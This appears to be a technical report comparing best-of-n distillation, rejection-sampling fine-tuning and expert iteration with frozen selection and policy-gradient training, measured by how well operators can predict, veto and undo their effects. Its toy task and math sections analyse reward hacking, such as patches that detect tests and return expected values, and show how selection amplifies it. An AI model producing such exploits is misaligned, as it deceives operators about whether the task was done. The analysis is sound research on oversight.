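# Best-of-n distillation and expert iteration as intermediate steps between selection and gradient training

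## What are these methods, and what question can they answer together?

In best-of-n distillation, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration, a developer samples many attempts at a task from an AI model, picks out the good ones and trains the model on them. These methods lie between two better-known practices, pure selection and policy-gradient training. In pure selection, the developer keeps the best of many attempts and leaves the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) unchanged. In policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, every batch of attempts changes the weights according to how well each attempt scored.

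An operator who wants a coding agent to fix a stubborn bug can start fifty copies of the agent in parallel, run the project's tests on each patch, merge one that passes and discard the rest. In this report, an attempt means one complete output of a model on a task, whether a one-line answer or an agent run of several hours. The scorer, which ranks or passes the attempts, can be a program that checks answers (here, the tests), a learned reward model, or a person. The practice is common. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that related techniques often lie behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a single query.

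This operator appears to have a good deal of control. A patch is text that somebody can read before it goes anywhere, veto if it does something underhand, and delete if it causes trouble later. The agent itself stays the same from one day to the next. Policy-gradient training produces a new set of weights through many small updates, and nobody can go into those weights and delete the update that produced a bad habit.

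Selection and policy-gradient training differ in two respects. Selection picks whole attempts and leaves the weights unchanged, while policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities attempt by attempt and changes the weights. If selection gives better control, either difference could be the reason. Best-of-n distillation and expert iteration separate these explanations because they pick whole attempts but also change the weights. Suppose all the methods reach the same score. If models trained on selected attempts are as easy to predict, restrict and undo as selection with frozen weights, then picking whole attempts explains the better control. If they behave like policy-gradient models, the frozen weights explain it. Different aspects of control may have different causes.

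Some existing arguments for selection were made about methods that also train the model. *RAFT* (2023) presents a procedure that ranks samples by reward and fine-tunes the model on the best ones. The paper claims that a developer who monitors the filtered dataset can keep the algorithm from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and this claim does not depend on frozen weights. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) fears nearly the opposite, that repeated fine-tuning on top-scoring outputs can drive a model towards patterns the scorer overrates, until its outputs score highly but are worthless. Both arguments are based on how the methods work, and both could be right if someone reading the dataset would miss those patterns.

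Operators also have a commercial reason to care, since frozen selection is expensive. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) identifies the main drawback as the need to generate n samples for every use. The problem is worse for a live voice assistant, because the selection step needs complete candidates and the system therefore cannot start speaking while it is still generating. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this as its reason for training the selection into the model. Operators who start with frozen selection because it seems safe will eventually be tempted to do the same, and will want to know how much control they would lose.

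### Policies, distances and two kinds of reward

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation, and Patel uses "policy" and "model" interchangeably for language models. A model with a selection step is also a policy, because if it draws sixteen answers and returns the best, each possible answer still has some probability of being returned, usually different from its probability under the model alone.

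KL divergence measures how far one such distribution has moved from another. For a new policy $P$ and an original $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of the difference in log-probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the original model answers a certain question with "yes" half the time and the new one does so nine times in ten. The divergence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swap the two models and the figure becomes 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although Lambert observes that practitioners call it one.

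Training is on-policy when the attempts come from the current version of the model, rather than an earlier version or another model. Lambert notes a looser usage, in which preference data counts as on-policy if it comes from the same family of models. The strict sense is more useful here because the methods differ in how outdated their samples can become.

A scorer seldom measures exactly what the operator wants. The proxy reward is the score being optimised, and the gold reward is a separate measure that represents what the operator wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the gap between the two in a synthetic setup. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of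 answers, trained other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised against these proxies. Gold reward first rose and later fell. This setup is cheap and makes the gap exactly measurable, but it cannot reveal any fault that the 6-billion-parameter model fails to detect. An exploit is an attempt that scores well without doing the task as intended. The standard example is a patch that detects the test suite and returns the expected values.

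### From frozen selection to policy gradients

Best-of-n sampling draws n independent attempts from the model and returns the one that the scorer ranks highest. It is the most common form of frozen selection, which means choosing among attempts without changing the model's weights. The term "rejection sampling" can confuse newcomers because Gao and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-n with no training, while Lambert uses it for a procedure that ends in training.

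Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that one sample from it follows the same distribution as the winner of a best-of-n draw. The simplest method is to draw n responses from the starting model, rank them, and fine-tune on the winners by supervised learning, which raises the probability of the winning text token by token. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* calls this SFT-BoN, and with unlimited data its ideal solution is the best-of-n policy itself. *BOND* (2024) instead derives the exact probability that a given output wins the draw, then trains the model towards that distribution.

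Other versions also train on low-scoring attempts, so these affect the weights, which they don't under plain imitation. For the voice assistant, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* took the model's lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, sampled alternatives from the same generator, scored everything again and paired the highest-scoring candidates with the lowest. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) then widened the gap in probability between the better and worse response in each pair.

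A single round of best-of-n distillation can make the model only as good as best-of-n applied to the model from which it started, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Developers can go further by repeating the process. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes distillation in which the reference model is also gradually updated, which brings the method closer to expert iteration.

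Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples attempts once, keeps those that pass the scorer and trains on them by ordinary supervised learning. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more completions for each prompt. Keeping the best completion for each prompt gives every prompt one example, whereas keeping the highest scores overall favours easy prompts over hard ones. In Lambert's illustration with five prompts and five places, the second rule takes two examples from one prompt and none from another. Under the first rule, RFT and SFT-BoN are the same procedure, though the names reflect different aims, since distillation has a definite target distribution and RFT only has a filter.

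Expert iteration repeats the cycle of sampling, selection and training, each time sampling from the newly trained model. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes it as alternating between policy improvement and distillation. Policy improvement uses a search procedure on top of the model to produce samples from a better policy, called the expert. Distillation then moves the model towards the expert by supervised learning on those samples. For language models, the search is often just sampling and filtering. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drew 96 samples per question in its exploration phase. *Echo Chamber* (2025) drew 64 per problem in a set of school mathematics exercises, kept those with the right final answer and removed duplicates.

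Recipes for expert iteration also differ in where each round of training begins. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, sampled from the newest model but restarted training from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, and *Echo Chamber* did the same. The final weights then come from training the original model on one last dataset, which a person could read in full, although earlier rounds influenced its contents. In one of its set-ups, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* instead kept samples from earlier rounds, so the training set grew and a bad example from the first round stayed in it.

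If each round lasts for only one update, the method becomes on-policy training on successes only. The model makes a batch of attempts, the developer drops the failures, the successes change the weights once, and the updated model makes the next batch. This is close to a policy gradient method. Zelikman and colleagues observe that when the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, just as if they had been filtered out.

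Full policy-gradient training also uses the failed attempts. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, weights each attempt by its reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the model's average reward. An attempt that scores below the baseline gets a negative weight, and the update makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to estimate the baseline and limits how far each update moves the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt as the baseline. Patel introduces these algorithms as fixes for rejection sampling, where discarded attempts give the model no information about what to avoid. The discarded attempts also take extra compute, since generating ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means a million generations for 100,000 training examples.

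### Why there is no single dial

| Method | Do the weights change? | How often do fresh samples replace old ones? | Do failures push the model? | Does use require the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen best-of-n | No | At every use, always from the same model | No | Yes |
| Best-of-n distillation | Yes | Never, or once per round if repeated | No under plain imitation; yes with winner–loser pairs | No |
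| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Yes | Never: one batch serves for all the training | No | No |
| Expert iteration | Yes | Once per round | No | No |
| On-policy training on successes only | Yes | After every update | No | No |
| Policy-gradient training with failures | Yes | After every update, or every few | Yes | No |

In the table, a failure "pushes" the model when the update contains a term that comes from the failed attempt. Training on successes alone also makes other attempts less likely overall, because probabilities add up to one. But it does this whether or not those attempts are failures, and a failure that resembles a success may become more likely too.

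The columns do not change together down the rows, so the methods do not form a single scale from selection to gradient training. Moving from frozen best-of-n to distillation changes two things: the weights are updated, and the scorer is no longer needed when the model is used. From RFT to expert iteration and then to on-policy training, the main change is the age of the samples. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes expert iteration as online but more off-policy than PPO. Distillation on winner–loser pairs does not fit this order, because failures also affect the weight updates even though the samples may be as old as in RFT.

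The table omits some methods, such as inference-aware fine-tuning, which *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* discusses. This method trains the model to produce good candidates for best-of-n, which is still applied at use. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, because best-of-n benefits from variety among the n attempts. Use still requires the scorer, so an operator can veto each output, but the model's weights are no longer unchanged. An experiment that compares only the two ends of the table changes every factor at once, so it cannot show which one mattered.

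### Measuring control

Controllability is how well an operator can predict, restrict and undo what an optimisation process does to a system. It is too broad to measure all at once, but an experimenter can split it into five quantities and measure each separately.

1. Gold reward at equal proxy reward. Bring two methods to the same score on the same prompts, then measure what the operator actually wanted. The method with less gold reward has got more of its score from exploits or from noise in the scorer.
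2. Off-target change, meaning any change in behaviour or ability that the scorer did not ask for. A model that trains on arithmetic may get worse at translation. Frozen selection cannot alter an ability, but it can alter what reaches the user, for instance when the scorer rates long answers higher and only long answers get through.
3. Whether inspection of the kept attempts predicts later behaviour. Under frozen selection the attempt that the operator reads is the one that goes into use. A trained model goes on to produce attempts that nobody has read, so the test is to forecast its behaviour from the kept set and check the forecast on new prompts.
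4. Whether a vetoed behaviour stays out. An unchanged model goes on producing the behaviour at the old rate, and the operator has to apply the veto again at every use. For a trained model, one removes every example of the behaviour from the kept set and counts how often it appears after training.
5. The cost of undoing the change. With frozen selection, the operator corrects the scorer or switches it off. A developer can restore a trained model from a saved copy, but that discards the good changes with the bad ones. Removing one habit and keeping the rest takes further training, and its price in computation and lost reward is measurable.

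All five comparisons match the methods on proxy reward ("matched reward") rather than on KL divergence, for reasons that Gao and colleagues give. In their experiments, the divergence of best-of-n grew only with the logarithm of n, reaching about 10 nats at 60,000 samples per prompt, whereas the divergence of PPO without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to either reward, which raises the divergence without affecting either one, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and that the methods look much more alike when compared by proxy score.

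Without matching, a weak optimiser would be mistaken for a controllable one. The methods differ in how well they optimise, and their ranking varies between studies. *Echo Chamber* found that expert iteration consistently performed worse than PPO in models of 150 million parameters. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024), summarising the earlier experiments in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, reports that it matched or outperformed PPO. If expert iteration showed fewer exploits in the 150-million-parameter models, the most likely explanation would be that it had optimised less.

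### Origins

Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), for the board game Hex. A tree search acted as the expert and planned strong moves, a neural network learned to generalise from them, and the improved network guided the next search. Zelikman and colleagues applied this loop to written reasoning in 2022. Their 6-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. After several rounds, the model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. In 2023 *RAFT* and ReST, the latter by Gulcehre and colleagues, applied the same idea to language models more generally, and *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* cites both as evidence that expert iteration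 improves a model's responses. The term "rejection sampling" goes back further, to a technique for drawing random numbers that Patel credits to von Neumann in 1951.

### A toy task

A single invented task can illustrate all of the methods with the same numbers. In this example, 70% of a base model's attempts fail, 25% succeed honestly, and 5% are exploits. The scorer rejects the failures and passes everything else, so it cannot tell an exploit from an honest success. The gold measure counts only the honest successes. Methods that filter need only the scorer's pass or fail result, but methods that rank also need an assumption about whether the scorer places exploits above, below or level with honest successes. A person who reads the passing attempts may recognise some of the exploits and remove them. The operator hopes to gain control this way, and whether that works depends on what happens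 after the removal.

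## What happens when best-of-n selection is written into the weights?

Best-of-n needs a scorer to rank attempts and pick a single winner. Suppose the scorer in the toy task ranks exploits first, honest successes second and failures last. Real scorers can do this by accident. For example, if two patches pass the same tests and the scorer ranks the faster one higher, a patch that returns memorised answers will rank above one that computes them. With this ranking, we can calculate exactly how selection changes the mix of attempts, and therefore what a model would learn by copying the winners.

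### The distribution of the winner

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one attempt from the base model scores $s$ or less. The best of n attempts scores $s$ or less only if all n do. Because the attempts are independent, this happens with probability $F(s)^n$, which is the cumulative distribution of the best score.

The chance that a particular output wins follows by subtraction. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it for a model with finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores:

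$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^{-}(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a base attempt scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

In the toy task, $y$ can stand for a whole class of attempts. With n = 8, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. The probability that none of the eight is an exploit is 0.95⁸, or 66.3%. In the remaining 33.7% of draws, at least one attempt is an exploit, and best-of-n selects an exploit. It selects an honest success in 60.6% of draws.

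| n | Failure wins | Honest success wins | Exploit wins | Exact KL (nats) | Usual formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 57.4% | 18.5% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 5.8% | 60.6% | 33.7% | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 43.7% | 56.0% | 1.58 | 1.84 |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 2.78 | 3.17 |

Exploits rise from one in twenty attempts to nearly all, and at large n they displace honest successes as well as failures. This happens because the scorer ranks exploits above honest successes. If it scored them equally and broke ties at random, exploits would make up one in six of the passing winners at every n.

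Best-of-n selection from a frozen model can make an output at most n times as likely. *BOND* writes the distribution of the selected output as the base probability of each output times a multiplier that cannot exceed n. With best-of-8, an exploit that the base model produces once in a million attempts would therefore still appear less than once in 100,000 attempts.

Researchers often summarise the gain as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which an attempt from the new policy outscores a fresh attempt from the base model. Ties aside, the best of n attempts loses only if the fresh attempt is the best of all n + 1, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate for best-of-n is therefore n/(n + 1), or 88.9% for n = 8 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound in general. The win rate measures proxy reward, and in the toy task exploits account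 for most of the wins at n = 64.

### How far selection moves the model

The usual formula for the KL divergence treats scores as continuous. Replace each attempt's score by its quantile $u$, the fraction of base attempts that score lower. For the base model, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average log-density:

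$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the winner's $\log u$ averages −1/n. The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a scorer that prefers 1. Best-of-10 returns 1 in all but about one run in a thousand, so increasing n further changes almost nothing. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

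The formula fails here because it assumes that every extra draw brings a new candidate. Once the best output is likely to appear several times among the n, further draws mostly repeat it. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely output, so the formula is accurate as long as n²δ is far below one. The toy task has only three kinds of outcome, so the error is visible even at n = 8. The task's divergence can never exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, the value when every winner is an exploit, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

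These toy figures assume that attempts within a class are tied. If the scorer also ranked the exploits among themselves, probability would shift within the class, and the true divergence at n = 8 would rise towards 1.20. Long texts are closer to this case without ties. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* argues that the formula is nearly exact for them, because any particular response is so improbable. The error matters more for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and short numerical answers, where the formula overstates how far frozen selection is from the base model. Beirami and colleagues offer a correction that experimenters can calculate from the base model's probability for each winner.

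### Repeated rounds compound

Distillation, unlike frozen selection, lets a developer apply selection to the results of earlier selection. After one perfect round, a single attempt from the new model has the score distribution $F^n$. The best of n attempts from that model has the distribution $(F^n)^n=F^{n^2}$, and after k perfect rounds the result is

$$F^{\,n^k}.$$

So k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one draw of best-of-$n^k$ from the original model. In the toy task, the first round of eight raises the exploit rate from 5% to 33.7%. In the second round, the probability that none of the eight attempts is an exploit is 0.663⁸, or 3.8%, so an exploit wins 96.2% of the time, as in the n = 64 row of the table.

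Repeating best-of-n distillation reduces sampling, because two rounds of best-of-8 need 16 attempts per prompt, while one round of best-of-64 needs 64. It can also make the strength of the selection easy to miss. A developer who runs three rounds of best-of-8 is training the model toward best-of-512, which can make an output up to 512 times as likely as it was in the original model, compared with up to 8 times for a single round.

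*BOND* turns the identity into a training method. It repeatedly distils best-of-n from an anchor, a copy of the model that the developer updates during training. In a summarisation experiment, runs with n = 2 or 4 updated the anchor every 1,000 steps, while comparison runs with n = 4, 8 or 16 kept the original anchor. Reward kept rising in the moving-anchor runs but levelled off in the fixed-anchor runs, sooner for smaller n. For the same gain in reward, both kinds of run showed about the same divergence, as the identity predicts. The levelling off is useful to an operator because it gives training a definite endpoint, whereas with a moving anchor someone has to decide when to stop.

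### How different is the target from that of reinforcement learning?

Policy-gradient training of language models usually maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward. Best-of-n also multiplies base probabilities by a factor that increases with the score, roughly $F(y)^{n-1}$.

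*BOND* makes the correspondence exact by showing that best-of-n is the ideal solution of the penalised problem when the penalty β is 1/(n − 1) and the reward is the logarithm of the attempt's quantile, plus a small correction for repeated outputs. A larger n therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, with β equal to 1/7 for best-of-8 and 1/63 for best-of-64.

Two other results show that the targets are even closer. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives the policy with the highest possible win rate at each level of divergence, and finds that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point lower, with the widest gap at n = 2. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions about the model, that best-of-n and the ideal solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning become equivalent for long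 outputs if n grows exponentially with output length.

If frozen selection proves easier to control than policy-gradient training, the ideal target is unlikely to be the main reason, given these results. The difference would more plausibly come from how training moves the weights towards the target and where the weights end up if they don't reach it.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. An exploit that scores far above the honest attempts gains nothing over one that narrowly beats them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would favor the higher-scoring exploit. *BOND* conjectures that this property makes its reward more robust to reward hacking. That may be true for outlying scores, but it offers no protection against a scorer that ranks attempts in the wrong order, since exploits still take over in the toy calculation, which uses only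 ranks.

### Fitting a model to the winner

Supervised learning on the winners would ideally reproduce the best-of-n distribution, but in practice it works rather badly. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports only marginal improvement over the starting model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that it traded reward against divergence poorly. Supervised learning uses only the winners, and three more elaborate methods each add another source of information.

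BOND adds the model's own attempts. Its loss combines the KL divergence in both directions, a mixture known as the Jeffreys divergence. The forward direction averages over the winners:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\left[\log\pi_n(y)-\log\pi(y)\right].$$

Only the second term depends on the model $\pi$, so minimising the divergence in this direction is the same as supervised learning on winners. It trains the model to give probability to everything that might win, which can spread its probability too widely. The backward direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n)$, averages over attempts from the model in training. The developer samples one such attempt, compares its score with those of several attempts from the reference model, and estimates its quantile as the fraction it equals or beats. A policy-gradient step then changes the attempt's probability according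 to the logarithm of that quantile, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. This direction concentrates the model on likely winners and can make its outputs too similar.

The BOND researchers tested the mixture on summarisation with n = 8, using 16 reference attempts per prompt to estimate quantiles. They measured closeness to best-of-n with the same two divergences that the mixture combines. Weighting the two equally reduced both. It also raised the quantile of the model's attempts about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than pure imitation did.

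Sampling sixteen reference attempts per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the practical version, J-BOND, samples two from the moving anchor. The better of the two is the supervised training example. In the policy-gradient part, the model's own attempt gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor attempts and zero otherwise. A median attempt loses to both anchor attempts a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is a quarter of −log 16, which equals its log quantile, log ½.

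Early in training on the toy task, J-BOND would make exploits more common mainly through imitation. The better of two anchor attempts, which the policy learns to imitate, is an exploit 9.75% of the time, nearly double the base rate. The policy-gradient part barely distinguishes exploits from honest successes, because it penalizes an honest success only when both anchor attempts are exploits, which happens once in 400 cases.

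On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. This is evidence that J-BOND optimises reward well, but the reward was measured with the same reward model used in training, so the comparison can't show whether J-BOND exploited that model's flaws. Google used J-BOND for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

Amini and colleagues' variational best-of-n uses only the backward direction. Its reward for an attempt is the log-probability that the attempt would win a best-of-n draw, and another term discourages the model from becoming too uniform. The developer first samples reference attempts for every prompt and stores the estimated distribution of their scores, then trains the model with PPO. Because n is only a number in the reward, raising it from 10 to 100 needs no extra sampling. In tests on 5,000 prompts, estimates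 from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600. With n = 10, even 32 samples, which took ten minutes to collect, produced competitive models.

Amini and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews, with GPT-2 as the writer and a sentiment classifier as the scorer. They varied the strength of each method and found which settings lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other fine-tuned model did better on both reward and divergence. Variational best-of-n accounted for half of these settings by both win rate and average reward. Plain PPO accounted for 4% by win rate and 33% by average reward. Frozen best-of-n did better than every fine-tuned model. The researchers plotted its divergence with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so its true position is at least as good as the one shown.

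A second test, at n = 100, used summaries of Reddit posts and a larger reward model for evaluation than for training. Frozen best-of-n again had the highest win rate and reward, and variational best-of-n came closest. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures, where the model sticks to its most likely words, but the two had similar win rates at higher temperatures. The gap between frozen and variational best-of-n could still be large for individual posts. For one post about a couple stuck in a rut, the evaluation scores were 3.08 for the starting model's summary, 4.59 for PPO's, 6.79 for variational best-of-n's and 9.18 for frozen best-of-n's.

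BoNBoN takes its extra information from the losers. For each prompt the developer samples n attempts and keeps the best and the worst. One part of the loss is supervised learning on the best. The other compares the pair, following an earlier preference-training method called IPO:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi(y_{\text{worst}})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{worst}})}-(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k\right)^{2}.$$

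The first two terms measure how far training has raised the log-odds of the best attempt over the worst, relative to the reference model $\pi_0$. The last term is the average increase that an exact best-of-n policy would show. The choice of n fixes this value (18.15 for n = 8), so the developer has no penalty strength to tune. If this loss is used alone, the model can reduce it by making both attempts less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The supervised part prevents this by keeping the best attempt likely.

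*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* tested the method on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In dialogue, with n = 8, the trained model won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8 sampling from the starting model itself. Models trained by ordinary preference methods could match this win rate, but some wrote responses of nearly twice the average length. The same reward model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the 85% win rate measures how well the method reproduces selection but does not measure whether people would prefer the answers.

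BoNBoN did much worse in Amini and colleagues' tests, where it accounted for only 4% to 7% of the settings on the Pareto front and did well on Reddit summaries only at low temperatures. Each distillation method looks best in the paper that proposes it, and the ranking among them remains open. Studies more consistently find that best-of-n sampling from a frozen model outperforms the models trained to imitate it.

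The losses complicate using distillation as an intermediate case between selection and gradient training. Half of BOND's loss is a policy gradient, and variational best-of-n uses PPO throughout. Both aim at the distribution that selection would produce, but they train toward it by raising or lowering the probability of the model's own attempts. Only supervised learning on winners isolates the step of training on selected attempts, and it matches that distribution least closely. An experimenter therefore has to choose between isolating that step and matching the distribution closely, or include both methods.

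### What a perfect fit still changes

Suppose a distilled model reproduces the best-of-8 distribution exactly on every training prompt. On those prompts, one sample from it is statistically indistinguishable from the winner of eight samples from the frozen model, but the operator's position has still changed.

The formulas above apply to one prompt at a time and place no constraint on prompts the developer never scored. Frozen selection scores outputs on each new prompt, while a distilled model has to generalise from its training prompts. If those prompts come from software projects whose tests reward memorised answers, and a new project has hidden tests that catch such answers, frozen selection would use the new tests and discard them, but the distilled model might keep writing them. The limit on exploits also no longer applies, so an output on an unscored prompt can exceed eight times its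 original probability.

The available evidence on new prompts is more about quality than exploits. Amini and colleagues trained only on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships, then tested on posts from those forums and from others. Most methods did about equally well on both sets. That is encouraging, but the sets are similar, and a test of average quality could easily miss a bad habit that had carried over from one to the other.

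Distillation also removes the rejected candidates. When an exploit wins a best-of-8 draw from the frozen model in the toy task, the other seven attempts include an honest success 87% of the time. An operator who recognises the exploit can veto it and take the honest attempt instead. The distilled model produces only one attempt, so an operator who vetoes it must draw again. After one round of distillation this is a minor drawback, because 60.6% of new attempts are honest successes.

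After two rounds of distillation, honest successes become rare. The twice-distilled model and frozen best-of-64 both return an exploit 96.2% of the time, so they look equally bad to anyone who sees only the output. But the 64 frozen candidates almost certainly include an honest success, since the base model still succeeds honestly in a quarter of its attempts. The distilled model needs about 27 draws on average to produce one. Someone who can recognise exploits could fix the frozen system immediately by changing the scorer, but the distilled model now rarely makes the attempts that a better scorer would choose. Whether real training also erodes abilities or variety that the scorer never affected is a separate empirical question.

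Finally, the distilled model works without the scorer. In a frozen system, a correction to the scorer takes effect on the next draw, while a distilled model keeps the old scorer's preferences until someone retrains it. The frozen system can also withhold its answer when all eight attempts fail, which happens 5.8% of the time in the toy task. The distilled model fails just as often, but there is no score to reveal the failure.

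An operator could keep the scorer running beside the distilled model. As a pass-or-fail check, the scorer would catch the failures. But if the operator again drew eight attempts and returned the one with the highest score, the same flawed ranking would be applied twice, which would make the flaw worse. By the rule for repeated rounds, best-of-8 on top of a distilled best-of-8 would return exploits 96.2% of the time.

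### A comparison from robotics

A recent experiment in robot control comes close to testing selection against a trained substitute. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, trained a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and compared two ways of turning its estimates into behaviour. In the first, a proposal policy suggests eight candidate actions and the robot performs the one the critic rates highest. In the second, a separate actor produces one action directly. They trained this actor by gradients through the critic, adjusting the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate, with a penalty for deviating from the proposal policy.

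The Square task requires a robot arm to fit a square nut onto a peg. After 500,000 steps, best-of-n succeeded 96% of the time and the trained actors 78% to 90%, depending on the strength of the penalty. By one million steps, the best actor had caught up. Tool Hang is harder because the arm must assemble a frame and then hang a wrench on it. Best-of-n reached 91%, while the actor stayed near zero at all ten penalty strengths tested. On a puzzle task that used only recorded data, the actor peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n improved throughout and reached 40%.

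Swerdlow and colleagues attribute the gap to the actions each method can reach. Best-of-n chooses among actions sampled from the proposal policy, so it stays close to the data. The actor follows the critic's gradient and can reach actions far from the data, where the critic's estimates may be badly wrong. A robot that performed an action because the critic overrated it would be exploiting the critic's error. This explanation is plausible, but the actor also has to produce each action in a single step, while the proposal policy takes ten, and one step may be too few for a task as intricate as Tool Hang.

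The paper calls this actor "distilled", but it was never trained to imitate the winners of best-of-n draws, so its failure is not evidence against BOND or related methods. On the best-of-n side, the proposal policy and the critic both continued to train. On the two robot-arm tasks, the proposal policy learned partly from the robot's own past actions, many of which had won earlier draws, so the process resembles expert iteration more than selection with frozen weights. Its success suggests that choosing among sampled candidates can help even while the weights change, at least when the measure is task success. A third condition, with an actor trained to imitate the winning actions, would have been more informative. If that actor had also reached 91% on Tool Hang, the result would have pointed to the critic's gradients as the cause of the failure, and if it had failed, to the attempt to replace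 eight candidates with one.

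## How far is expert iteration from policy-gradient training?

When the scorer only passes or fails attempts, expert iteration and policy-gradient training make the same first update. They then diverge, mainly because expert iteration reuses old attempts and discards failures. Across studies, the resulting drop in task performance ranges from almost nothing to well over ten points of accuracy.

### The same first step

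Let $r(y)$ be 1 if attempt $y$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a prompt. The plain policy gradient, which is REINFORCE without a baseline, weights the gradient of each attempt's log-probability by its reward and averages over attempts from the current model $\pi$:

$$\nabla p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\middle|\,y\text{ passes}\right].$$

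Failed attempts drop out of the policy gradient because their reward is zero, leaving the average gradient over passing attempts multiplied by the pass rate $p$. Supervised learning on the kept attempts follows the same average without the factor $p$. At the start of training, the kept attempts come from the model being trained, so the two updates point the same way and differ only in size, which the learning rate can compensate for. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

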